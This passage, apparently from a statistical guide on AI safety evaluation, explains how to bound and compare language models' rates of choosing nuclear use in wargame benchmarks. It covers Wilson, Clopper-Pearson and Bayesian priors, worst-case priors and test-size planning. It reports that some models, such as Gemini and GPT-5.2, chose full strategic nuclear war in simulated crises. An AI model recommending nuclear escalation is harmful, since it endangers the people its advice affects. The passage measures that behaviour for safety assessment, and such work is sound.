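The first term is the interval's midpoint. It equals the share of nuclear choices after adding about four imaginary runs, half of them with a nuclear choice, so it is higher than the observed share when nuclear choices are rare. With a count of zero, the interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), or 3.84/(n + 3.84).

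Gemini 3 Flash chose full strategic war in one of its 14 seats, an observed share of 7.1%. The 95% intervals differ widely:

| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Wald (standard error) | −6.3% | 20.6% |
| Bootstrap | 0% | 21.4% |
| Wilson | 1.3% | 31.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.2% | 33.9% |

The Wald and bootstrap intervals both include zero, which the one observed case rules out. Their upper ends are also more than ten percentage points lower than those of the other two intervals. These are the two worst methods, and relying on them could lead someone to underestimate how dangerous Gemini might be.

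### How often the intervals contain the true rate

An interval with a sensible shape can still miss the true rate more often than its stated confidence level allows. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) distinguishes exact methods, which have at least the stated coverage at every true rate, from approximate methods, which come near the stated coverage but may fall below it at some rates. Clopper-Pearson is exact, while Wald and Wilson are approximate.

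In the earlier example of a model with a true rate of 1% and 100 runs, the Wald interval contains the true rate in 63% of tests, the Wilson interval in 92% and the Clopper-Pearson interval in 98%. The Wald interval misses the true rate almost only when the count is zero, and it then makes the model look safer than it is. When the count is three or more, the whole Wilson interval lies above 1%, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

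More runs don't reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the coverage for a true rate of 0.5%, with defects in factory production in mind. Coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 runs, then drops to 79.2% at 592.

Coverage drops between 591 and 592 runs because a count of one no longer gives an interval that contains the true rate of 0.5%. When *x* is 1, the upper end of the Wald interval is about 2.96/n, which is just above 0.5% at 591 runs and just below it at 592. At 592 runs, counts of zero and one both give intervals that miss the true rate, and together these counts have a probability of about 20%. Coverage recovers as the number of runs grows, reaching 94.8% at 953, and then falls to 85.2% at 954.

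Many of the 11 popular textbooks that Brown and colleagues checked allow the Wald interval if the expected number of events is at least 5 (or 10), a condition nobody can check without knowing the true rate. Even with five expected events, coverage can fall to 87.5% or lower. Brown and colleagues cite Newcombe's 1998 comparison of seven methods for a single proportion among the studies that found the Wald interval erratic even at rates far from 0 and 1. The Wilson interval's coverage in large samples stays at or above 92% as long as at least one event is expected.

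When fewer than one nuclear choice is expected, the Wilson interval's coverage can fall to 84%. This happens when the true rate is about 0.18/n, or 0.18% for 100 runs, because a single nuclear choice then puts the interval's lower end above the true rate. These errors also overstate the model's rate of nuclear choices.

For up to 40 runs, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian. For more runs, they prefer the simpler Agresti-Coull interval. Its best-known version adds two events and two non-events to the data, then applies the Wald formula. This is easy to teach, but when events are rare the lower limit can be negative. For 0 of 14, the interval is −3.4% to 25.6%. They call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above its stated confidence level.

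Several statisticians objected in comments published with the article. George Casella was uncomfortable with an interval that falls short of its stated confidence, writing that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta disputed the premise that too much coverage is as bad as too little, and asked whether anyone would rather hire a fortune teller who falls short of the advertised accuracy than one who exceeds it. They also found that the Blyth-Still-Casella interval, a refinement of Clopper-Pearson that never falls below 95% coverage, is on average shorter than the Wilson interval with 25 runs and true rates below 10%. For rare events, a researcher can therefore guarantee coverage without a longer interval, though the calculation needs specialised software.

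The objection that the bound is wasteful is even weaker for a one-sided bound at a count of zero, because no smaller bound could guarantee 95% coverage. Suppose a researcher replaced 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with some smaller number *u*. A model whose true rate was just above *u* would produce a count of zero with probability about (1 − *u*)ⁿ, which is more than 5%, and the bound would be too low each time.

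The one-sided Wilson bound is smaller than the exact one-sided bound but has lower coverage. It uses 1.645 in place of 1.96, and since 1.645² is about 2.7, the bound when the count is zero is 2.7/(n + 2.7), or roughly 2.7/n. A model with a true rate just above this bound makes no nuclear choices in about 7% of tests, so coverage is only about 93%. With 14 runs, the Wilson bound is 16.2%, compared with 19.3% for the exact bound, and its coverage falls below 92%.

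Suppose a model passes if its bound is below 3%. With the Wilson bound, 88 runs without a nuclear choice are enough, and a model with a true rate of exactly 3% has a 6.9% chance of passing. The exact bound requires 99 such runs, which keeps that chance below 5%.

The two-sided Wilson interval does not have this defect at zero. From about 50 runs upwards, its upper end is slightly higher than Clopper-Pearson's (3.70% against 3.62% for 100 runs). Total coverage can therefore hide how often each end is wrong. The guide *Confidence intervals for Proportions* calls it essential that errors divide evenly between the two ends in non-inferiority tests, which are meant to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin. A test meant to show that a nuclear rate is below a target is similar, because in both cases only errors at one end lead to a wrong approval.

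### The dispute over error bars for model evaluations

The same disagreement exists in the evaluation of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued that evaluations are experiments and should come with a measure of uncertainty, which most published scores lacked. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an unseen, infinite population of possible questions. The central limit theorem then applies, so the average score over many independent questions is approximately normally distributed, whatever the distribution of the individual scores. Miller therefore recommends reporting the standard error next to every score and taking 1.96 standard errors on either side as a 95% interval. When each question is scored 0 or 1, this is the Wald interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary in most cases, because the theorem covers any evaluation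 with scores of finite variance and "a large number of questions".

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied that many evaluations no longer have a large number of questions. Good questions for advanced models are expensive to write, so specialised benchmarks often contain only tens or hundreds per task. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some normal-theory intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

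To measure coverage, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 evaluation datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval from the central limit theorem contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Both this interval and the bootstrap did worse in smaller datasets. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval had coverage close to the nominal level at every size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend these two and, like Brown and colleagues, consider Clopper-Pearson too wide for ordinary use.

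The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Miller's recommendation applies only when there are many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of them. They deliberately give no exact threshold, because the size at which the approximation becomes safe depends on the case. They argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and perform no worse in large samples, so nobody needs to decide whether a sample is large enough.

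For nuclear choices, however, the relevant count is the number of events rather than the number of questions, because the normal approximation needs many events and many non-events. Miller uses an invented model that solves 83.6% of a 164-question programming test. It fails about 27 questions, and with that many failures the choice of method hardly matters. The Wald interval runs from about 78% to 89%, and the Wilson interval from 77% to 88%.

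NDM Bench is 180 times as large, but the approximation is still poor at very low rates. If a model's true rate is just over 0.01%, the 29,580 answers will contain about three nuclear choices on average. The Wald interval then covers the true rate only about 79% of the time, as it does with 592 runs at a rate of 0.5%, even if all the answers are independent. The two methods agree to within 0.01 percentage points for GLM-4.7, which chose nuclear use nearly 290 times, or in 0.98% of its usable answers.

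Bowyer and colleagues drew true rates evenly between 0 and 100%, so their simulations understate the problem for rare events. Most of the simulated models had rates in the middle of the range, where the normal approximation works fairly well. With 100 questions, coverage averages 92.5% over all those models but is 63% at a true rate of 1%.

Miller and Bowyer and colleagues agree that related questions need separate treatment, though they recommend different corrections for it.

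### Comparing two models

Payne infers from the counts that Claude has a limit on escalation. Claude often threatened a strategic strike but never started a full strategic war. Payne writes that this limit "appears learned rather than architectural", since Gemini and GPT-5.2 were both willing to start one. Outcomes differ most between Claude (0 of 14) and GPT-5.2 (2 of 14).

Fisher's exact test measures how surprising such a split would be if the two models had the same true rate. It holds the total fixed at two strategic wars in 28 seats and treats every seat as equally likely to have produced them. The chance that both belong to GPT-5.2 is then 14/28 × 13/27, or 24%. The chance that both belong to Claude, which would be just as extreme, is also 24%. The two-sided p-value is the sum, 0.48, so two models with identical rates would split two strategic wars this unevenly about half the time.

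An interval for the difference is more informative than the p-value alone. Newcombe's hybrid score method, also from 1998, combines the two models' Wilson intervals. It puts GPT-5.2's rate between 10 percentage points below Claude's and 40 points above, a range that includes zero. Claude's upper bound of 19.3% doesn't establish a difference either, because it exceeds the shares observed for the other two models.

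Miller's formula for comparing two models adds their squared standard errors and takes the square root. Claude's count of zero gives it a standard error of zero, as if its rate were known exactly. The resulting interval, from −4 to 33 points, also includes zero but is narrower than the evidence justifies.

The case for a ceiling weakens further for two reasons. First, counting only deliberate choices excludes GPT-5.2's two accidental cases, and comparing Claude's 0 of 14 with Gemini's 1 of 14 gives a p-value of 1. Second, the comparison focuses on Claude because Claude had no cases. If three strategic wars fell at random among the 42 seats of three identical models, at least one model would have none 76% of the time.

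A defender of the ceiling could answer that most seats never came close to full strategic war, and that only the seats that did are informative. Claude made a strategic threat in nine seats and went no further in any of them. Its median peak was about 850, the rung of the strategic threat, both with and without a deadline. That pattern fits a ceiling. But 0 of 9 puts the upper bound on the rate at 28%, and comparing it with Gemini's 1 of 4 on the same basis gives a p-value of 0.31. Claude may well have a ceiling that the other models lack, but Payne's counts are too small to establish it.

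GPT-5.2 would have needed five strategic wars in its 14 seats for its difference from Claude, which had none, to reach the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. If the shares had stayed at 14% and 0%, reaching that threshold would have taken about 42 seats per model, three times as many as each had.

Small samples can still reveal large differences. GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 line in one of six seats without a deadline and in all eight with one. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.003 for this difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the deadline may not be the whole cause because, as Payne points out, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios.

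### Which interval to use

The plan written before the first run should also specify the method, because the upper limit for Gemini's 1 of 14 ranges from 20.6% to 33.9% depending on which method is used.

| Purpose | Method | With a count of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a rate is below a target | One-sided Clopper-Pearson bound at 95% | 3/n |
| The same, where a wrong pass would be very costly | One-sided Clopper-Pearson bound at 99% | 4.6/n |
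| Describing several models in one table | Two-sided Wilson interval for every model, including those with no events | 0 to 3.84/(n + 3.84) |
| A two-sided interval with guaranteed coverage | Clopper-Pearson, or Blyth-Still-Casella where software is available | 0 to 3.7/n with Clopper-Pearson |
| Comparing two models | Fisher's exact test, with a hybrid score interval for the difference | Both still work |
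| Rates based on many dozens of events and of non-events | Wald interval, though Wilson is just as easy | Wald must not be used |

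## Choosing a prior and showing how much it decides

If a model makes no nuclear choice in thirty runs, the 95% upper bound on its rate of nuclear choices is 9.5%. Anyone deciding whether to use the model would rather know how likely it is that the rate is below a target. The bound can't be read that way because it is calculated from the probability of the data at a given rate, not the probability of a rate given the data.

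Suppose a model makes no nuclear choice in 300 runs, which bounds its rate at just under 1%. Suppose also that every model is either restrained, with a rate of 0.1%, or dangerous, with a rate of 2%. A restrained model has a 74% chance of making no nuclear choice in 300 runs, and a dangerous one has a 0.23% chance. If the two types are equally common, 99.7% of the models that pass this test are restrained. If only one model in 1,000 is restrained, that share falls to 24%, although the bound is still just under 1%.

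The share of each type before the test is a prior. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each possible rate by the probability of the data at that rate, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. This gives the posterior, from which we can calculate the probability that the rate is below the target. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars, warn that the two kinds of "confidence" have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on either.

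### Updating a Beta prior

A true rate can take any value from 0 to 1, so the prior has to be a curve over that whole range. The Beta distribution is convenient because its density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Multiplying the two only changes the second exponent:

Beta(a, b) and no nuclear choices in *n* runs → Beta(a, b + n)

If *x* of *n* runs end in a nuclear choice, a Beta(a, b) prior gives a Beta(a + x, b + n − x) posterior. The prior's parameters therefore act like imaginary earlier runs, *a* with a nuclear choice and *b* without. The prior mean is a/(a + b).

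The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate as equally likely. After 30 clean runs it becomes Beta(1, 31), with a mean of 1/32, or 3.1%, and a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/31), or 9.2%. This is close to the 95% confidence bound of 9.5% because its formula differs only in using *n* + 1 in place of *n*. Someone who accepts the uniform prior can say there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 9.2%.

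The posterior mean is also the probability that the next run will end in a nuclear choice. For the uniform prior, it equals (x + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. In Laplace's example, if the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years and we know nothing else, the odds that it will rise tomorrow are about 1.8 million to one. He added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands why the sun rises.

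The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. The rule that produces it gives equivalent answers whether the researcher works with the rate, its logarithm or the odds. The uniform prior lacks this property because a prior that is flat in *p* is far from flat in the logarithm of *p*.

The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), adds no imaginary runs. Its density is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), and the area under that curve is infinite, so it is not a proper probability distribution. The posterior is still proper if the data contain at least one nuclear choice and at least one run without one. For example, one nuclear choice in 30 runs gives Beta(1, 29), whose mean is the observed share, 1/30. If no run contains a nuclear choice, the area near p = 0 stays infinite, and the posterior has neither a mean nor a bound.

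| Prior | Posterior after 0 of 30 | Mean | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 31) | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | Beta(½, 30½) | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | Beta(0, 30), improper | None | None |

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives two kinds of interval for a count of zero under a uniform prior. After 30 clean runs, the shortest 95% interval goes from 0 to 9.2%. The other kind cuts 2.5% of the probability off each end and goes from 0.08% to 11.2%. The second is a poor summary of a count of zero because it leaves out the rates closest to zero, which fit the data best.

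The posterior also predicts future counts. After 1,000 runs with no nuclear choices, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three for the *average* number in another 1,000 runs, but the actual number can be higher by chance. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that people sometimes confuse the two, and suggest a "Rule of Four" for the actual number. Under the uniform prior, the probability of no nuclear choices in the second 1,000 runs is about a half, of exactly one a quarter, of two an eighth, and so on. The probability of three or fewer is about 93.75%, and of four or fewer about 97%.

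### No nuclear choices in 1,000 runs

Suppose the target rate is 1 in 10,000 and a model has made no nuclear choices in 1,000 runs. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the model meets the target is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰¹, or 9.5%. (In a spreadsheet, this is BETA.DIST(0.0001, 1, 1001, TRUE).) Under the Jeffreys prior, it is about 35%.

A third option is the log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to 1/*p*. It gives every factor of ten the same probability, so a rate between 1% and 10% is as likely as one between 1 and 10 in a million. If the prior runs from 10⁻⁸ to 1, the posterior probability of meeting the target is about 83%.

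| Prior | Probability of meeting the target before any run | After 1,000 clean runs | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.01% | 9.5% | about 1,050 |
| Jeffreys | 0.64% | 35% | about 82 |
| Log-uniform, 10⁻⁸ to 1 | 50% | 83% | about 5 |

The same runs lead to answers between 9.5% and 83%, and much of that difference existed before the test. A uniform prior makes it almost certain from the start that the model will miss the target, while the log-uniform prior gives even odds.

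The last column shows a second effect. A model with a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of making no nuclear choice in 1,000 runs, so the test can hardly distinguish it from a model that never makes one. But 1,000 runs without a nuclear choice do make a rate above about 0.3% unlikely. The uniform prior puts 99.7% of its probability above 0.3%, and the test removes most of that, which multiplies the odds by about a thousand. The log-uniform prior puts only 32% above 0.3%, so there is less to remove.

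The lower end of the log-uniform prior also affects the answer. Starting the prior at 10⁻⁶ lowers the 83% to 71%, and starting it at 10⁻¹² raises it to 91%. As the lower end approaches zero, the probability approaches 100%, and the prior has the same problem as Haldane's. A thousand runs provide almost no information about whether 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹² is the better lower end.

### A prior with weight on exactly zero

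None of these priors allows for a model that never makes a nuclear choice. Under the uniform prior, the probability that *m* more runs will all be clean after *n* clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 clean runs, the probability that the next 10,000 will all be clean is only 9%, and it approaches zero as *m* grows. Jeffreys thought this was unfair to scientific laws, which people accept as holding without exception after a finite number of observations. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) recounts that he proposed setting aside part of the prior for the two extremes, "never" and "always". This proposal is different from the Beta(½, ½) prior. If each extreme gets a quarter of the prior, a formula in *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) gives the probability of "never" after *n* clean runs as (n + 1)/(n + 3). The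 paper calls the construction ingenious but ad hoc.

A simpler version puts half the prior on a rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half uniformly. If the rate is zero, 30 clean runs are certain. If it comes from the uniform part, their average chance is 1/31. The posterior probability of exactly zero is therefore

½ / (½ + ½ · 1/31) = 31/32 = 97%

If the prior puts half its weight on a rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half uniformly, 30 clean runs raise the probability of exactly zero to 97%, which is remarkably high for so few runs. The purely uniform prior gives the same model a 0.3% probability of a rate below 1 in 10,000. The 97% also depends heavily on how the other half is spread. If that half is log-uniform instead, the same runs raise the probability of exactly zero from 50% to just 56%. Thirty clean runs can't distinguish a rate of zero from one in a million, though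 they can show that the model doesn't strike in a tenth or half of all cases.

Another reason to doubt a rate of exactly zero is that a strike has some probability, however small, unless a sampling cutoff such as top-p excludes it in every line of reasoning the model might produce. For most purposes, "exactly zero" is better read as "too small ever to matter", which requires specifying how small that is. The hypothesis of a zero rate is easy to refute, though, since a single nuclear choice reduces its probability to zero.

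### The dispute over zero events

Statisticians have argued about this case for decades, mostly with medical examples. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%, which is 12 times the old risk. With a Beta(a, a) prior, the bound ranges from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on the value of *a* chosen between 0 and 1. Winkler and colleagues conclude that the usual "noninformative" priors are not really noninformative when the count is zero. These priors also put half their probability on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent.

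They recommend basing the prior on what people already know. Suppose doctors expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and are 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both beliefs. If none of 167 patients then has a reaction, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the upper bound is 0.11%, a sixteenth of the bound given by the rule of three.

That example also shows how an informative prior can go wrong. With a first parameter as low as 0.042, nearly all the probability lies close to zero. The prior's median is roughly one in 700 million, so a doctor who adopted it would be giving even odds that the new agent is almost perfectly safe before any patient had received it. This implication comes from the shape of the Beta curve, not from either of the two stated beliefs, and with a count of zero the data do little to correct it.

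Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen defended the uniform prior, also called the Bayes-Laplace prior, in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008) and again in their article on the rule of three. They found that, among the common noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one proposed by Zellner agree with the rule of three. Geisser made a separate argument for the uniform prior in *On Prior Distributions for Binary Trials* (1984), starting from predictions of what someone will observe. Someone with no idea how many of the next 100 runs will end in a nuclear choice might treat every count from 0 to 100 as equally likely. If they do so for every number of runs, their prior for the rate has to be uniform.

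The main argument for the Jeffreys prior is its coverage. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that two-sided 95% Jeffreys intervals with 20 observations contain the true rate 95.1% of the time on average. It also notes that the uniform prior may pull estimates from small, lopsided samples too far towards 50%. Brown and colleagues recommended the Jeffreys interval for up to 40 runs and saw it as a slightly less cautious version of the Clopper-Pearson interval. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* finds a close mathematical connection between the two intervals.

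Good average coverage is not enough when the question is whether a rate lies below a target. The one-sided Jeffreys bound after 30 clean runs is 6.2%, but a model whose true rate was just above that would get through 30 runs cleanly about 15% of the time. The uniform prior gives a bound of 9.2%, and a model just above that would get through cleanly 5.5% of the time. The Jeffreys prior has infinite density at zero, so it adds weight to the low rates that clean runs already suggest. The uniform prior is therefore the more cautious default for a pass-or-fail test.

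But neither prior is neutral. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, points out that the usual priors pull the estimate towards either the boundary or the middle, most strongly when events are few. In the example with 1,000 clean runs, Kerman's proposed neutral prior, Beta(⅓, ⅓), gives a 51% probability that the rate is below the target of 1 in 10,000. The other two default priors give 9.5% and 35%.

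Winkler and colleagues also object to reducing the posterior to a cautious upper bound. The newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's bound as the rate of false positives gives a 1.8% chance that the baby has the disorder. Using the posterior mean, with a prior based on medical advice, gives 5.3%. The seemingly cautious bound made the illness seem less likely because it overstated the chance of a false alarm.

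For nuclear choices, a high estimate of the rate is normally the cautious one, so using the bound doesn't cause this problem. But the bound is still the wrong number for some purposes, such as calculating the expected number of nuclear choices in 10,000 future runs. That number is 10,000 times the posterior mean. After 1,000 runs with no nuclear choices, it is about 10 under the uniform prior, 5 under Jeffreys and 0.9 under the log-uniform prior. Using the 95% bound instead of the mean would give 30.

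### Priors built from other models

An informative prior for a new model could come from results for models that researchers have already tested. On NDM Bench, Jensen and colleagues measured rates of nuclear use between 0.65% and 1.93% for six of their eight models. These six rates have a mean of 0.99% and a standard deviation of 0.48 percentage points. A Beta(4.3, 429) prior has the same mean and standard deviation.

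This prior counts for as much as 433 imaginary runs, so it takes a lot of data to change it. After 30 clean runs the mean only falls from 0.99% to 0.93%. If a ninth model gave 29,580 answers without choosing nuclear use, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, the probability that its rate is below 1 in 10,000 would be just 30%. The uniform prior gives 95%. (Both figures treat the answers as independent.)

A new model may not resemble the models used to fit the prior, and the benchmark already contains two that don't. Under the six-model prior, the chance of a result like Claude's was about one in 80 million. Fitting the prior to all eight models gives roughly Beta(1.5, 196) and raises the 30% for the ninth model to 89%. The choice of which models to include, made before the new model is tested, can therefore matter more than tens of thousands of clean answers.

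A prior with two groups fits the eight models better. Such a prior might give a new model a 75% chance of resembling the six and a 25% chance of belonging to a restrained group with rates below 1 in 10,000, which appears to include Claude and GPT-5.2. A model like the six has a 0.6% chance of producing 1,000 clean runs, while a restrained one has at least a 90% chance. After 1,000 clean runs, the new model therefore has at least a 98% chance of belonging to the restrained group.

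This is far more encouraging than the 9.5% from the uniform prior, but it depends on assuming that no model falls between the groups. A model with a rate of 1 in 2,000 would make no nuclear choice in 1,000 runs 61% of the time, yet the two-group prior gives such a model almost no probability. Eight models are too few to show that the gap is empty. They are also not a random sample, and Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the specific versions they tested. The other models can reasonably be used to argue that rates of 50% are unlikely on this benchmark, but they fall well short of showing that a rate of 0.05% is unlikely.

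### The worst prior that fits a few stated beliefs

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the shutdown systems of nuclear power stations, often face the same problem. Their tests produce no failures, and they know too little to specify a full prior distribution. With conservative Bayesian inference, they need to state only a few beliefs that evidence can support, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below some level. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Bishop and colleagues published an early version in 2011, and Strigini, Zhao and others have since extended it.

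Zhao and colleagues work this out for a belief with two numbers, a goal *ε* and a confidence *θ* that the rate is no higher than the goal. The question is whether the rate is below a less demanding target, *t*. If the tests produce no failures, the worst prior consists of just two points. It puts all of *θ* at *ε*, the highest rate that the belief allows, and the rest just above *t*, where a model that misses the target is hardest to catch. The probability of meeting the target is then at least

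θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − t)ⁿ)

In their main example, the target is the fatality rate of human drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A classical test needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the cars meet this target. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

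In the example of 1,000 clean runs and a target of 1 in 10,000, suppose an assessor is 50% sure that the model's rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. The formula then gives 52% confidence that the rate meets the target. A starting confidence of 90% becomes 91%, and 10% becomes 11%. In the worst case, 1,000 clean runs therefore multiply the odds by only 1.09. With the uniform prior they multiplied the odds by about 1,050, but mainly by ruling out high rates that perhaps nobody believed in.

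The method can't support a claim stricter than the goal. If the only stated belief is about rates below 1 in 100,000, no number of clean runs will justify a claim of 1 in a million, because the worst prior puts no probability below 1 in 100,000.

The prior with weight on exactly zero also has a stricter version. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses it for software that may have no faults, combining a stated probability of no faults with the worst possible distribution for the case in which there are some. If an assessor gives a 50% probability to a rate of exactly zero and says nothing about the rest, the worst prior puts the other half at a rate too small for the test to detect. The probability of exactly zero then stays at 50% after 30 clean runs, instead of rising to 97%. Clean runs still support a more modest claim: after 1,000 of them, the probability that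 the next 1,000 will also be clean is at least 83%, wherever the other half lies.

These two answers come from different worst-case priors, and neither prior should be reused for the other question. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim. The worst-case prior for a bound on the rate may be too optimistic about the chance of getting through the next 1,000 runs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that a deliberately cautious analysis can also be dangerously optimistic when the log counts failures without recording their type. This is another reason to log nuclear threats and nuclear use separately.

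Zhao and colleagues also consider how much testing is needed when a new version replaces the tested one, as happens with language models every few months. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the 69 million miles its assessor needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it must drive another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it must drive 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch.

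The worst prior explains this apparent paradox. It assigns the 20% doubt to the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one just misses the target. Clean miles by the old version make that possibility more likely. The old version also had a 90% belief in its favour, while the new one has only the weaker belief that it is no worse. An assessor of Claude Sonnet 5.5 who wanted to rely on Sonnet 4.5's clean record would first have to assign a probability to the newer model being worse.

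### Reporting the result

A report on a count of zero should use more than one prior, because the range of results shows readers how much of the answer comes from the test rather than the prior. This follows robust Bayesian analysis, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes as the study of how sensitive results are to the inputs. Conservative Bayesian inference reports only the unfavourable end of that range.

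The table gives the probability that a model's rate is below 1 in 10,000 after different numbers of clean, independent runs. The last row uses the worst prior for someone who starts out 50% sure that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000.

| Prior | Before any run | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 33,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.01% | 9.5% | 63% | 96% |
| Jeffreys | 0.64% | 35% | 84% | 99% |
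| Log-uniform, 10⁻⁸ to 1 | 50% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Worst case | 50% | 52% | 71% | 95% |

The number of clean runs needed to reach 95% depends heavily on the prior. The log-uniform prior needs about 6,000, Jeffreys 19,200, the uniform prior 30,000 and the worst case 32,700. With about 33,000 or more clean runs, the model passes at 95% under all four. A more sceptical prior would require more runs.

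A report can follow these steps:

1. Before the first run, choose the target and at least three priors, including the uniform prior and one that gives the model a fair chance of meeting the target.
2. Show the probability of meeting the target under each prior, both before and after the runs.
3. If a prior draws on other models, list them, explain why any were left out, and show the result without that prior.
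4. Give the number of clean runs at which all the priors would lead to the same decision.
5. Find the prior that would only just change the decision, and ask experts whether they find it plausible.

The last step adapts a suggestion in *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) and spares experts from drawing a whole curve. After 1,000 clean runs, for example, a Beta(1, *b*) prior gives a 95% probability that the model meets the target only if *b* is at least about 28,960. That minimum is equivalent to nearly 29,000 imaginary clean runs, and choosing it means being 94% sure, before any testing, that the model meets the target. An expert who finds that unreasonable has rejected every prior of this form that would let the model pass.

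For the model with 1,000 clean runs, the report could read: "The model made no nuclear choices in 1,000 runs. The probability that its rate is below 1 in 10,000 is between 9.5% and 83%, depending on the prior. After about 33,000 clean runs, that probability would be at least 95% under all four priors."

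## Planning how many runs a target needs

The examples above used 1 in 10,000 as a convenient round target. A real target depends on how often people will consult the model and what total risk of a nuclear recommendation they would accept across those consultations. A short formula then gives the number of test runs, although there are several ways to spoil the result afterwards.

### Setting the target rate

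Suppose a defence ministry expects to consult a model *N* times and accepts a probability *q* that at least one answer recommends nuclear use. If the consultations are independent and share the same rate *p*, the requirement is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ q

For small *q*, this means *p* can be at most about *q*/*N*. With 10,000 consultations and an accepted risk of 1%, the target for *p* is about one in a million.

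By the rule of three, a test with no nuclear choices needs about 3/p runs, or 3N/q. If the accepted risk is 1%, the ministry needs about 300 test runs for each consultation it plans to hold.

Fewer runs are needed if most consultations have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 concern a crisis in which a strike is conceivable, and the model never recommends one in the others. The target per crisis consultation is then 1 in 10,000, so 30,000 simulated crises are enough, rather than 3 million. But this number depends heavily on the figure of 100, and a single real crisis could produce hundreds of consultations in a week.

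For comparison, the United States has numerical limits on accidental nuclear detonation, known as the Walske criteria after the official who first set them out. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) limits the chance that faulty components set off a warhead before launch to one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million per accident or other abnormal event. If the conventional explosive inside the weapon goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

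These limits apply to weapons. An advisory model does not automatically need the same numbers, because people would have to act on its recommendation before anything exploded. But the ministry's 1% risk over 10,000 consultations, or about one in a million per answer, is ten million times the one-in-a-billion limit for a warhead's lifetime. The per-answer target is therefore less excessive than it sounds.

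### Runs needed if none may be nuclear

Solving the equation for the 95% upper bound, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, for *n* gives the number of clean runs that brings the bound down to the target:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The result is rounded up. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Target rate | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
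| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

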